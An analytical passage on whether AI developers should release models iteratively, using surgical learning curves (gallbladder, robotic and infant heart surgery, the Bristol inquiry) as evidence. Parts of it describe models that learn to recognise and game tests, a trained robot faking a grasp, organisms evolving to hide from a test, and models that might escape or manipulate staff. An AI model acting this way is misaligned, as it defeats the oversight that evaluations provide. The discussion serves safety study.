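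Developers now release often, with one new model every two months. Whether the changes are small is harder to judge, because a model can change little on most measures and a lot on the one that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that the persistence of a model the company paused that summer gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Experience with models that did shorter tasks was probably a poor guide to these failures.

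Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, objected that gradual release may expose the world to harmful abilities and behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with them. Releasing in small steps limits the harm but does not remove the objection. The objection is stronger if the developer already knew of a fault, because it then cannot claim that only use could have revealed it. If nobody could have found the fault without use, some people were going to face it eventually, and the developer was choosing which people and how many.

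Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports iterative deployment of current models with proper precautions, but his *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* disputes three assumptions behind the 2025 statement. He does not expect AI to remain a mere tool that people direct, since competition will push companies to give it more independence. He also thinks ordinary economic life, in which people keep their property and basic rights, may not survive. And he rejects the assumption that progress will involve no sudden "phase changes", or points where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats.

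Such a point can arrive even when a model's abilities improve smoothly. Suppose models get steadily better at recognising tests. The tests stay useful for years, then become nearly worthless within a few releases, once models can reliably tell them from real use. Mowshowitz expects the most dangerous changes to combine a failure of safety methods with new abilities that make the failure worse, because those abilities often cause the failure.

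Mowshowitz concludes that iterative deployment is good only if a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. In his view, OpenAI did this with GPT-2, testing whether the model was harmless while the company could still turn it off. That is a little generous, because OpenAI could withhold the next version but could not recall one it had already released. Mowshowitz would let developers move much faster when they keep control of the model.

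He also argues that a release's effect on other people can matter more than what the developer learns from it. ChatGPT sharply increased the use of language models, as well as interest in and spending on them, and brought OpenAI money and attention. A company that releases each model as soon as it is ready also encourages others to do the same. A developer that weighs only the safety lessons against the direct harm will overlook these effects, which may be good or bad.

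### Problems that stay hidden

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is much more pessimistic about learning by trial and error. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and fix it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that if this process is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives. He thinks the cases in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where the process fails, so people trying to prevent disaster should concentrate on those.

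It can break down when problems stay hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's behaviour and the developer trains it towards what they approve of, has the same fault. In one experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. Such training can fix some problems and make the rest harder to see.

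Another risk is that nobody asks the right question. For example, someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly, and share the plans online without thinking to ask whether other people could easily turn it into a bomb. Wentworth compares this with leaded petrol, whose harm took decades to become clear. Asking another AI which questions to ask helps only if people can check its answers, and a medieval lord who was told that a strange powder would explode could not easily have checked the claim.

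Wentworth was writing about alignment research, not rules for release. His argument also applies to tests before release, since testers can also miss hidden problems and forget to ask important questions. Wide use brings in more people with more questions, but if a member of the public is the first to realize that the plans could be used to make a bomb, the plans are already public.

A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth presents a false choice between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. A little mathematics makes the disagreement clearer. Let *x* be the amount of useful iteration that people do, and *T* the amount that aligning AI requires, which nobody knows. Iteration succeeds if *T* is no greater than *x*. If people raise *x* slightly to *x* + *d*, the chance of success rises by:

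P(*x* < *T* ≤ *x* + *d*)

The commenter thinks there is a real chance that *T* lies in this range, so extra work can make the difference. Wentworth thinks the chance is negligible. In his view, iteration will almost certainly not be enough, and if it is, ordinary business will probably be enough without extra work, since companies fix the faults that customers notice. His near-certainty relies heavily on analogies, which show that iteration can fail but not how often it will. The commenter's view that difficulty varies by degrees seems more plausible, although it does not tell us where *T* lies.

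Another commenter suggested that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe, because people have a limited number of attempts before it is too late and the problem keeps changing as AI becomes more capable. Wentworth agreed. This version of his argument is probably the most useful for decisions about release. Each release gives a developer another chance to learn, but if it also speeds up rivals, everyone may have less time to use the lessons.

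### Control over development

Defenders of early release respond to the demand for proof by arguing, with good reason, that pre-deployment tests are unreliable too. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use. If developers can write some of the most useful tests only after seeing real failures, they cannot fully prove that a model is safe before anyone uses it. But these failures occurred in internal use, so they do not show that public release is necessary.

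Rick Korzekwa, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that tests are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes the usual approach, in which a company builds a product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa thinks this approach cannot prevent the main risks of advanced AI.

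His first reason is that tests are weak, and one of his examples comes from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After every mutation, he measured the organism's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing in it. Ofria's test had removed every fast organism except those that hid their speed, so this happened without any intention to deceive.

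Korzekwa's second reason, which METR also gave later, is that a model can be dangerous before its release. For example, it might escape from the company's computers or manipulate the staff. He therefore thinks that rules must also cover development. He accepts that product-safety rules may be a useful part of a larger system, but he is reluctant to say what the other parts should be. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, Markus Anderljung and colleagues describe one option, a government licence for deploying a frontier model widely and potentially for developing it.

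*Beware delaying public deployment* starts from the same worry but favours early release, while Korzekwa wants rules on development itself. The two positions are compatible if governments can control development. If they cannot, a strict rule about release might leave the most dangerous stage unregulated and keep the public from finding out about it.

If developers had to show safety before training a model, they would know even less about how it would behave, so a licence would have to depend partly on other things, such as the company's security and its ability to stop a training run. Korzekwa thinks verifying the safety of highly capable AI may remain an unsolved problem for the foreseeable future. If it does, requiring proof of safety would in practice ban systems above some level of ability. Some critics would welcome that, but those who, like Hinton, expect AI to keep advancing need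 a standard that developers can meet, such as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. They would also have to define what level of risk is acceptable.

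## How surgeons' results change with experience

Surgeons who took up keyhole gallbladder removal around 1990 did not first have to show that its risks were acceptable. They learned the operation on their patients, and some published their results. These results are a good test of the first premise of the argument for early deployment, that experience improves outcomes, and on the whole they support it. But some hospitals learned much faster than others, and many surgeons do a new operation too rarely to get good at it.

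### Keyhole gallbladder removal

Damaging the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, is one of the worst mistakes a surgeon can make when removing a gallbladder. The patient may need further major surgery, and some patients die. *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Al-Kubati, 2010) estimates that once surgeons had standardised the open operation, they injured the duct in about one in 800 cases.

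In the keyhole (laparoscopic) version, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches a video screen. The surgeon cannot touch the tissue, the picture is flat, and the ducts appear from an unfamiliar angle. This makes it easier to mistake the bile duct for the cystic duct, the small tube the surgeon has to cut to free the gallbladder. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a historical review, gives injury rates of 0.5% to 1.5% for hospitals in the early 1990s. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), a US survey of 77,604 operations, found a rate of 0.6%, and significantly fewer injuries at hospitals that had done more than 100 of these operations. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a review for the US government, think the true rate was probably higher, because surveys tend to miss complications.

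Patients had good reasons to want the new operation anyway. *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (Southern Surgeons Club, 1991) reported an average hospital stay of 1.2 days. About 5% of patients had any complication, compared with 6% to 21% in published reports on open surgery. So while surgeons were learning, patients faced a higher risk of one rare, severe injury, but probably a lower risk of complications overall.

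Taken together, the Club's surgical groups injured the bile duct in 2.2% of the first 13 patients each group operated on and 0.1% of later patients. There were only seven injuries in total, so these percentages mean roughly six among the early patients and one among more than 1,200 later ones.

In *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1995), Moore and Bennett followed 55 surgeons through 8,839 operations. Of the several factors they tested, only the surgeon's experience with the operation was significantly associated with bile duct injury. Their model predicted a 1.7% chance of injury at a surgeon's first case and 0.17% at the 50th. If the risk followed a power law between those points, each doubling of experience would cut it by about a third.

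Moore and Bennett also reported that 90% of the injuries fell within a surgeon's first 30 cases. Gibbs and Auerbach describe this figure as a prediction, which seems likely because 90% of the 15 injuries is not a whole number. Risk clearly fell as surgeons gained experience, but 15 injuries are too few to determine the exact shape of the curve.

Two European hospitals published longer series. *Complications After Laparoscopic and Conventional Cholecystectomy* (Brune, Schönleben and Omran, 1994) covers the first 800 keyhole operations at a hospital in Ludwigshafen, Germany, and counts complications of every kind. *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (Schmidt, Ezer and Antal, 1997) counts only bile duct injuries at a hospital in Pécs, Hungary. The case numbers below are for each hospital as a whole, and the numbers of patients are calculated from the percentages.

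| Hospital and outcome | Operations | Rate | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwigshafen, any complication | 1–30 | 13.3% | 4 |
| | 31–70 | 7.5% | 3 |
| | 71–800 | 2% | 15 |
| Pécs, bile duct injury | 1–600 | 1.66% | 10 |
| | 601–1,800 | 0.50% | 6 |
| | 1,801–2,500 | 0.14% | 1 |

The fall from 13.3% to 7.5% at Ludwigshafen could easily be chance, because it is the difference between four patients and three. The fall to 2% over the next 730 operations is much less likely to be. At Pécs, the department took about three and a half years and 1,800 operations to bring its rate close to that of open surgery.

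Other evidence from this period suggests that the danger passed less quickly. *Bile duct complications after laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Adams, Borowicz and colleagues, 1993) covers 16 patients referred to a specialist centre in South Carolina. Surgeons who had already done more than 13 keyhole operations had caused 71% of the injuries. This is compatible with a falling risk, because surgeons do most of their operations after the 13th. But at the Southern Surgeons Club's rates of 2.2% and 0.1%, a surgeon would have to do about 700 more operations before 71% of the expected injuries came after the 13th. Few surgeons could have done that many by then, so the later risk was probably higher than 0.1% for many surgeons, unless the referred patients were unusual.

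Experience also did not remove the risk. In a Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach describe, surgeons injured the bile duct in 1.3% of operations when they had done fewer than 50, and in 0.35% after that. This lower rate is still nearly three times Al-Kubati's estimate for open surgery, and surgeons with more than 100 cases caused some of the injuries. Gibbs and Auerbach suspect that many of these errors occur because it is hard to judge what is on the screen, a difficulty that practice only partly overcomes. Results have since improved, and in *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues (2024) report recent rates of 0.08% to 0.3%, but they add that the injuries seem to be more severe than those from open surgery.

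### Other reasons for falling rates

Complications fell at both European hospitals even as surgeons took on harder patients, so a shift to easier patients cannot explain the fall. This matters because a falling rate alone does not prove that surgeons learned. Surgeons at Ludwigshafen initially turned away patients with an acutely inflamed gallbladder or previous surgery in the upper abdomen, but soon accepted them. Surgeons at Pécs used the keyhole method only for simple cases in the first six months, but by the last year of the series they used it for 95% of gallstone operations.

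The choice of patients and surgeons makes it harder to compare the old and new methods. Brune and colleagues reported complications in 2.7% of keyhole operations and 4.2% of open ones. But the patients who had open surgery were nine years older on average, and trainees did most of their operations, while a small group, half of them fully trained surgeons, did the keyhole operations. The hospital could not compare the two methods in a randomised trial because most patients refused open surgery by then, which is the problem Buxton's law describes.

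Equipment and technique also changed. Surgeons at Ludwigshafen began routinely X-raying the ducts during keyhole surgery in February 1992. Surgeons at Pécs came to suspect that electric current from their cutting instruments was burning the duct, so they used these instruments less near it. Schmidt and colleagues think this may have helped reduce injuries.

It is debatable whether the change at Pécs is a rival explanation to learning or an example of it. The surgeons changed their technique because of injuries they had seen, so the department had learned from experience. But once someone had discovered the danger, another hospital could have read about it and used the safer technique from its first operation. Similarly, an AI developer could learn about a fault from a rival's published report instead of repeating it.

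Average results may also improve because weak surgeons drop out. Suppose ten surgeons never improve, and five of them injure 1% of their patients while the other five injure 0.2%. Over their first 50 cases each, the average is 0.6%. If the five worse surgeons then give up the operation, the average falls to 0.2%, and the graph looks like a learning curve even though nobody has learned anything. Surgeons with good results might also attract more patients, so that skill leads to experience as well as experience to skill.

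This probably did not happen at Pécs, where the number of surgeons grew from four to six and then to 16. The newcomers should have pushed the injury rate up, but it kept falling, presumably because they benefited from what the first four had learned.

The most careful attempt to separate learning from these alternatives is a study of heart surgery. In *Learning from My Success and from Others’ Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino studied bypass operations in which the surgeon works on the beating heart instead of stopping it. Their data covered 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009, beginning soon after the method arrived. They measured whether the patient died in hospital.

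KC and colleagues adjusted for each patient's age, illnesses and other recorded risks. They also included a separate term for every surgeon, which in effect compares surgeons with their own earlier results, so that weak surgeons leaving and good ones staying would not produce a false curve. Terms for the hospital and for each month allowed for improvements in technology that affected everyone. After these adjustments, a surgeon with one standard deviation more experience (roughly the typical difference between surgeons) had about 17% lower odds of losing a patient, though the result was only weakly significant. Some of the improvement therefore seems to be learning, but it is much smaller than the tenfold fall in Moore and Bennett's model. The two studies covered different operations and outcomes, so comparing their figures cannot establish how much of a raw learning curve is genuine.

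### A curve that few surgeons finish

Surgeons have since begun to remove gallbladders with robots, controlling the keyhole instruments from a console. In the United States, the use of robots for this operation grew more than 30-fold in about a decade. The robotic operation appealed to surgeons partly because they could practise using the robot on an operation they already knew. When researchers found more bile duct injuries with the robot than with ordinary keyhole surgery, critics replied that surgeons who were still learning to use the robot might account for all the extra injuries.

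Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) tested this reply in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*. They studied 637,765 patients who had their gallbladders removed between 2010 and 2019, using records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. Surgeons used the robot for 15,145 of these patients and the ordinary keyhole method for the rest. The researchers estimated how 4,443 surgeons' injury rates changed with the number of robotic operations they had done, allowing for differences between patients and hospitals. Because Medicare covers only some patients, they scaled up each surgeon's count to estimate the total.

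Injuries fell as surgeons gained experience. But a surgeon would need to do between 300 and 450 robotic operations to match the average injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery, and 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten over the decade. Robotic surgery was growing fast, so many of them had probably started late in the decade, and some will have done far more operations since. Even so, most would have to do many times more to reach even 300.

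The range of 300 to 450 operations is uncertain. Very few surgeons had done that many, so the far end of the curve depends on a small and probably unusual group. Sheetz and colleagues also ran the analysis on high-volume surgeons alone to check for this kind of problem. Some surgeons may have used the robot before their first recorded case, but this would make the curve look shorter than it is. Overall complication rates were almost identical, at 21.8% with the robot and 21.5% without it, so patients who had robotic surgery do not seem to have been much sicker than the others.

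Supporters of robotic surgery have also argued that surgeons choose the robot for difficult cases. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, examined this with Medicare records on 737,908 patients. They used 60% of the records to build a measure of each patient's risk, then compared the two methods in the remaining 40%. Surgeons injured the duct about three times as often with the robot in every risk group:

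| Patient risk | Robotic | Ordinary keyhole |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Medium | 0.66% | 0.21% |
| High | 1.03% | 0.33% |
| All | 0.72% | 0.23% |

Low-risk patients did worse with the robot than high-risk patients did without it, so harder cases are unlikely to explain the difference, unless surgeons were responding to something the records missed. This study only partly confirms the earlier one, though, because several researchers worked on both and used much of the same data.

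Experienced robotic surgeons seem to do much better. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites reports on more than 4,000 robotic operations with major bile duct injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%. Supervised beginners can do well too. *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training* reports that surgeons and trainees with no robotic experience completed 441 operations at one teaching hospital without injuring anyone during surgery. If the true injury rate had been 0.72%, the chance of seeing no injuries in so many patients would have been only about 4%. Supervision may explain the result, although this hospital's patients may also have been healthier than those on Medicare.

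The same hospital's learning curve for operating time levelled off after about 50 operations, far fewer than the 300 to 450 given earlier. A surgeon may become fast long before becoming as safe as possible. Similarly, a developer that measured only how smoothly its releases went might conclude too early that it had finished learning.

This evidence suggests the critics were partly right, and the excess injuries may well come mostly from inexperience. But inexperience is a poor defence of how surgeons have used the robot, because a patient's risk depends on the experience their surgeon has at the time, and the surgeon may never gain more. If a surgeon stops after six robotic operations, those six patients have taken the extra risk and no later patient benefits from that surgeon's practice. Ordinary keyhole surgery was also available throughout, from surgeons who had mastered it during their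 training.

The share of surgeons who finish the learning curve can be misleading by itself, since a few busy surgeons might treat most of the patients. The better measure is the average result per patient, which Mullens and colleagues put at 0.72% for the robot and 0.23% for the ordinary method. Someone who defends early use by citing experts' results should show that experts will soon treat most patients.

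Thousands of surgeons each had to learn to use the robot separately, whereas an AI developer can correct a fault for all its users at once. But a developer can also replace a model before learning how to make it safe. If the lessons from the old model do not apply to the new one, the developer has to start learning again, much like a surgeon who keeps trying new operations.

### Why some hospitals learned faster

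Even when people do continue, the number of operations only partly explains how their results change. In *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001) studied 660 patients at 16 hospitals that had adopted the same new heart operation, performed through a small incision. They measured how long the operation took, adjusting for differences between patients. Experience reduced the time, but the rate of learning varied significantly between hospitals.

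*Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), an account by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports large differences between hospitals. All the hospitals had excellent reputations and sent teams to the same three-day course. One hospital was slower than average for its first seven cases. By the 50th, its estimated time was 132 minutes, compared with an average of 220. At the 40th case, the fastest hospital took 143 minutes and the slowest 305.

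The hospital that improved so much was a community hospital. Its surgeon chose people who had worked well together before, and the team talked to colleagues in other departments before the first operation. The people who had attended the course did the first 15 operations together before anyone new joined. One of the worst performers was a nationally famous academic centre that chose its team mainly by who was available. One of the four people it had trained missed the first operation, and the team did not meet to discuss cases beforehand. Its surgeon told the researchers, "I try to do something new on every case."

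Edmondson described other differences in an interview, Cath Lab Digest's *Shortening the Team Learning Curve* (2002). The faster teams rehearsed carefully before their first patient, and their surgeons encouraged nurses and other staff to speak up. Neither the hospital's fame nor the surgeon's seniority made a difference.

These comparisons are suggestive, but the researchers did not assign hospitals to different ways of working. A good surgeon might choose a stable team and also learn quickly for other reasons. Edmondson also said that some centres cared less about speed and that at least one was training junior doctors, which takes time. The study measured time, so it does not show that the fastest teams harmed the fewest patients.

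Still, safety probably depends on some of the same habits. A team that changes members and technique with every case will struggle to tell what caused a good or bad result. AI developers change a lot between models, so they may have the same difficulty. The findings also suggest that a developer with fewer users could learn more than a rival with many, if it studied its failures more carefully and made it easy for staff to report problems.

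### Whose failures teach

KC and colleagues also asked whether surgeons learned more from operations that went well or from those that went badly. They counted four kinds of earlier experience for each surgeon and estimated how each affected the next patient's odds of dying. The percentages here follow from their estimates:

| One more earlier operation | Change in the next patient's odds of death |
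|---|---|
| The surgeon's own patient survived | 0.7% lower |
| The surgeon's own patient died | 19% higher |
| A colleague's patient survived | No detectable change |
| A colleague's patient died | 3.5% lower |

Surgeons seemed to learn from their own successes and from the failures of others at the same hospital, but they did worse after their own failures. KC and colleagues suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and so see little reason to change. When a colleague fails, people are more likely to blame something the colleague did, and take care to avoid it.

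This explanation is plausible, but the data record deaths, not what surgeons thought about them. A surgeon who began accepting sicker patients might also have a run of deaths followed by more deaths, if the hospital's records did not fully capture how ill the patients were. The evidence that surgeons benefit from colleagues' failures was only weakly significant. Concerns about Francesca Gino's body of work are another reason to want independent confirmation. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* describes how some of her co-authors responded to those concerns with a project to review studies she led.

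KC and colleagues found that surgeons sometimes benefited from their own failures, and that these failures helped more when a surgeon had more past successes or when the surgeon's colleagues had also had more failures. Emmanouil Avgerinos and colleagues, who studied heart surgery, also concluded that failures can eventually lead to better results, but that they have a downside. The two findings are compatible if a failure at first disrupts a surgeon's work and only later improves it.

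Surgeons also cannot learn from failures they never hear about. At Pécs, the surgeons noticed only four of the 17 bile duct injuries during the operation. Al-Kubati cites research showing that even when hospitals discovered such injuries afterwards, they rarely gave the surgeon proper feedback. A surgeon could therefore have done 100 operations but learned from far fewer.

If people learn especially well from others' failures, AI developers should gain a lot from sharing reports of what goes wrong. This would also weaken the argument that a developer has to release its own models early to learn from their use, because it could learn from a rival's release. But the surgeons in this study worked in the same hospitals as the colleagues whose failures they learned from, and a competing company would probably reveal much less about its failures.

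### How far skill carries over

Surgeons who learned keyhole gallbladder removal in the early 1990s usually had long experience of the open operation, but this seems to have helped them less than one might expect. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a study in which senior trainees learning the keyhole method had about as many complications as established surgeons, even though the established surgeons had done far more operations in total and the trainees' patients were more complex.

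Experience can even make a new method harder to adopt. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) draws on 165 interviews at the 16 heart surgery hospitals. The teams' very precise routines for conventional surgery became a barrier when the new method required team members to work together differently.

Moving from one keyhole operation to another also takes practice. Studies that Gibbs and Auerbach reviewed suggested that surgeons needed about 15 to 20 cases to become proficient at gallbladder removal and 25 to 30 for a later keyhole operation to treat acid reflux, even though most surgeons who took up the reflux operation already had basic keyhole skills. *Transition from open to laparoscopic fundoplication* reports that complications during reflux surgery fell from 20% in one early group of patients to 4% in the next.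 Operating times kept improving after 100 cases.

Gibbs and Auerbach conclude that skill in one keyhole operation does not transfer to others, but these figures are not enough to show this. The reflux operation may be harder, and surgeons with no keyhole experience might have needed 60 cases to learn it. To measure how much skill carries over, researchers would have to compare experienced and inexperienced surgeons learning the same operation. The evidence does show that experienced surgeons still had a good deal to learn.

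The robotic gallbladder studies are a more direct test, because the organ and ducts are the same and only the tools differ. Surgeons using the robot already knew the anatomy, and most had presumably mastered the ordinary keyhole method. If all their skill had carried over, they should have matched their usual injury rate from the start. Sheetz and colleagues' results suggest they did not come close.

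In a more encouraging case, reported in *Short-Term Clinical Outcomes of Robotic and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Indian Patients* (Setty, Anusha and Ravikiran, 2025), a skilled keyhole surgeon who was new to the robot did 70 straightforward robotic operations without injuring a bile duct. They took about 22 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary method. But an injury rate of 0.72% would produce an average of only half an injury in 70 operations, so having none is very weak evidence of safety. The operating times do suggest that speed can carry over well to the robot.

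OpenAI's warning that lessons may not carry over to models trained by different methods probably applies to some lessons more than others. A developer's procedures for monitoring use and responding to incidents should still work with a new kind of model. Knowledge of how the previous model tended to fail might be much less useful, and a developer who relied on it could look for the wrong problems.

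## When early losses are repaid

Even if experience improves results, the later gains must still make up for the early losses, in a way that is fair to the people who bear those losses. The arterial switch, an operation on newborn babies, is a good test of this second premise because surgeons adopted it when they already had an older operation that seemed safer.

### Two operations for one defect

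Some babies are born with transposition of the great arteries, a defect in which the two main arteries grow from the wrong chambers of the heart. Blood that has just collected oxygen goes back to the lungs, and blood that needs oxygen goes round the body again. Surgery is the only lasting treatment.

In the Senning operation, the surgeon leaves the arteries alone and builds channels inside the upper chambers of the heart that make each stream of blood cross over and leave by the correct artery. The Mustard operation works in a similar way, and surgeons call both atrial switches. Their weakness appears later in life, because the chamber that normally pumps blood only to the lungs has to supply the whole body.

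In the arterial switch, the surgeon cuts both arteries and joins each to the correct chamber. The surgeon also has to move the coronary arteries, the tiny vessels that feed the heart muscle. The operation leaves the baby with a nearly normal heart, but a small error with the coronary arteries can be fatal within hours.

The Senning operation's results were hard to beat at first. *To Switch or Not To Switch?* (Rubay, de Leval and Bull, 1988) followed 100 babies whom the Hospital for Sick Children in London admitted between 1978 and 1986 and planned to treat with this operation. Twelve died before surgery, four died at surgery (about 5% of those who reached it), and 81% were alive at nine years. Three of the 12 early deaths came after the first month of life, while the babies were still waiting for the operation. Surgeons usually perform the arterial switch within weeks of birth, so comparing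 only deaths at surgery slightly favors the Senning.

Catherine Bull and colleagues later studied the same hospital's changeover in a 2000 BMJ paper. Early deaths were higher while the surgeons were adopting the arterial switch, but results afterwards were better than before the change.

American records show how long repayment can take. In *Long-term Survival for Arterial vs. Atrial Switch in d-Transposition*, 21.6% of babies died in hospital after an arterial switch, compared with 12.9% after an atrial switch. Among those who left hospital, 97.7% of the first group and 86.3% of the second were alive without a heart transplant 20 years later. Multiplying the two stages together gives the chance of getting through both:

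Arterial switch: 0.784 × 0.977 ≈ 77%

Atrial switch: 0.871 × 0.863 ≈ 75%

After 20 years, the arterial switch was therefore slightly ahead, despite its much worse start. But most of the patients who died after it were newborns, while many who died after the older operations had already lived for years. In total years of life, the arterial switch group was probably still behind, although it should have pulled ahead later if the trend continued. When the new operation made up for its early losses therefore depends on whether we count deaths or years of life.

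Another American comparison is less favourable. *Late Survival and Patient-Perceived Health Status of the CHSS Dextro-Transposition* (Delvin and colleagues) followed babies who had surgery at 24 centres between 1985 and 1990, when the arterial switch was still fairly new. Thirty years on, 80% of those who had the arterial switch were alive, about the same as after the Mustard (81%) and more than after the Senning (70%). The arterial switch had the lowest risk of late death, so its overall survival should be better once surgeons lose few babies at the start. Doctors did not assign the operations at random in either study, so differences between hospitals or babies may explain part of these results.

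The older operations also had early losses. CTSNet's *Long-Term Outcome of Mustard/Senning Correction for Transposition of the Great Arteries* summarises a study of 468 patients in Sweden and Denmark, 30% of whom died around the time of surgery. The risk was higher while surgeons had little experience of the procedure. By the time the arterial switch arrived, the method it replaced had become safer through operations on earlier patients, some of whom died.

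### When the totals cross

An invented example shows why a new method can be safer for the next patient long before it has saved any lives overall. Suppose that the old method always kills 8% of patients. The new one kills 4% plus an extra amount that shrinks with practice, so the risk at case *n* is:

4% + 16% ÷ *n*

This is a learning curve with a floor of 4%. The expected number of deaths is the sum of the risks of all the cases so far.

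| Case | Risk with the new method | Expected deaths so far, new | Expected deaths so far, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 7.2% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 5.3% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 13 | 5.2% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 4.3% | 2.72 | 4.00 |

The two methods are equally risky at case 4, and the new one is safer from case 5. But because the first three patients faced a lot of extra risk, total deaths don't fall below the old method's until case 13. By case 50, the new method has saved more than one life.

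The unit could not tell from its own results whether it had broken even. It would expect about one death in its first 13 cases with either method, and could easily have none or three. To find out, it would have to pool its results with those of other units.

Suppose ten units take up the new method, and each has to learn it from scratch. They break even only when each has done 13 cases, or 130 in all. If they share 100 patients equally, they should expect 8.7 deaths, compared with 8 under the old method and 4.8 if a single unit had treated everyone with the new one. The surgeons who tried robotic gallbladder removal a few times each were in this position.

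Changing the method too often has the same effect. If one unit treats all 100 patients but switches to a newer technique after every ten, and learns each technique from scratch, it should also expect 8.7 deaths. No technique reaches its 13th case, so none is used long enough to make up for its early losses.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that no experience carries over from one technique to the next. If the staff bring just three cases' worth of relevant experience to a new technique, they start at case 4 on its curve, where the risk has fallen to 8%, and their risk is never higher than with the old method. Similarly, an AI developer that replaces its models every few months may make up for its early losses quickly or never, depending on how much experience carries over from one model to the next.

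The example also involves only one patient at a time, but everyone who uses an AI model before its next revision may face the same risk. If 1,000 people used each version, the first three versions would cause about 173 more deaths than the old method, and it would still take 13 versions to offset them. If only ten people used each of the first four versions, there would be about 1.7 extra deaths, and a fifth version with 1,000 users would then save eight lives. Keeping early use small therefore helps a great deal if a developer learns as much from ten users as from 1,000, but that would contradict the fourth premise.

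### Thirty years in Vilnius

The university hospital in Vilnius, Lithuania, did a median of only four arterial switches a year. Jonas, Jakutis and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions after Arterial Switch*, report what happened to its patients from 1989 to 2019:

| Decade | Babies | Survived | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Second | 56 | 47 | 84% (the paper prints 82%) |
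| Third | 44 | 42 | 95% |

The result in the last row would be respectable in many hospitals, but it came after 18 of the first 24 babies had died. Jonas and colleagues attribute the early deaths partly to the surgeons' learning curve, but they point out that economic and political difficulties also affected health care in Lithuania, which regained independence in 1990. Survival would probably have risen somewhat as conditions improved, even if the surgeons had learned nothing.

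The Vilnius hospital is far from making up for its early losses if only hospital deaths count, but it may be roughly level on long-term survival. Of these 124 babies, 29 died in hospital, and about 16 would have died at the American hospital death rate for atrial switches. At its latest death rate of 4.5%, the hospital would need about 155 more operations to make up the difference, which would take nearly 40 years at its usual pace. Over 20 years, the American figures imply that about 31 of the 124 would have died or needed a transplant after an atrial switch. Vilnius can expect to lose about the same number in total if its survivors do as well as the American ones.

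These rough calculations probably overstate the early losses in Vilnius, because the older operations would also have gone worse in a Lithuanian hospital in the early 1990s than they did in the United States. But if some of the first 24 families could have taken their babies to an experienced centre abroad instead of choosing an atrial switch in Vilnius, the hospital's early losses were much larger than either comparison suggests.

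### Bristol

For families in Bristol, an experienced centre was much closer. Janardhan Dhasmana, a heart surgeon at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, introduced the arterial switch there in 1988. He did 38 of these operations and 20 of the patients died, according to *The Bristol Scandal and its Consequences* (Elliott, 2015). Elliott was a children's heart surgeon in London at the time and later gave evidence to both official investigations. He recalls that surgeons in London and Birmingham were getting far better results.

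Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the Bristol hospital in 1988, noticed that operations took much longer than he was used to and began collecting data on the outcomes. By 1993 he had concluded that the death rates were above the national average. Dhasmana stopped doing arterial switches because he felt too many patients had died. Then, in 1995, colleagues encouraged him to operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday, although an official at the Department of Health had strongly advised against it. Dhasmana apparently put the chance of survival at 80% or more, but fewer than half the patients in his series had survived. Joshua died on the operating table.

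The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Dhasmana, his senior colleague James Wisheart and the hospital's chief executive, John Roylance, guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register. A public inquiry followed. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical English unit.

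The inquiry criticised the idea of learning curves. It concluded that the people in charge would have recognised the problem only if they had stopped "muddling through" and given up the then-prevailing principles "of optimism, of 'learning curves', and of gradual improvements over time". It admitted that this judgement relied partly on hindsight.

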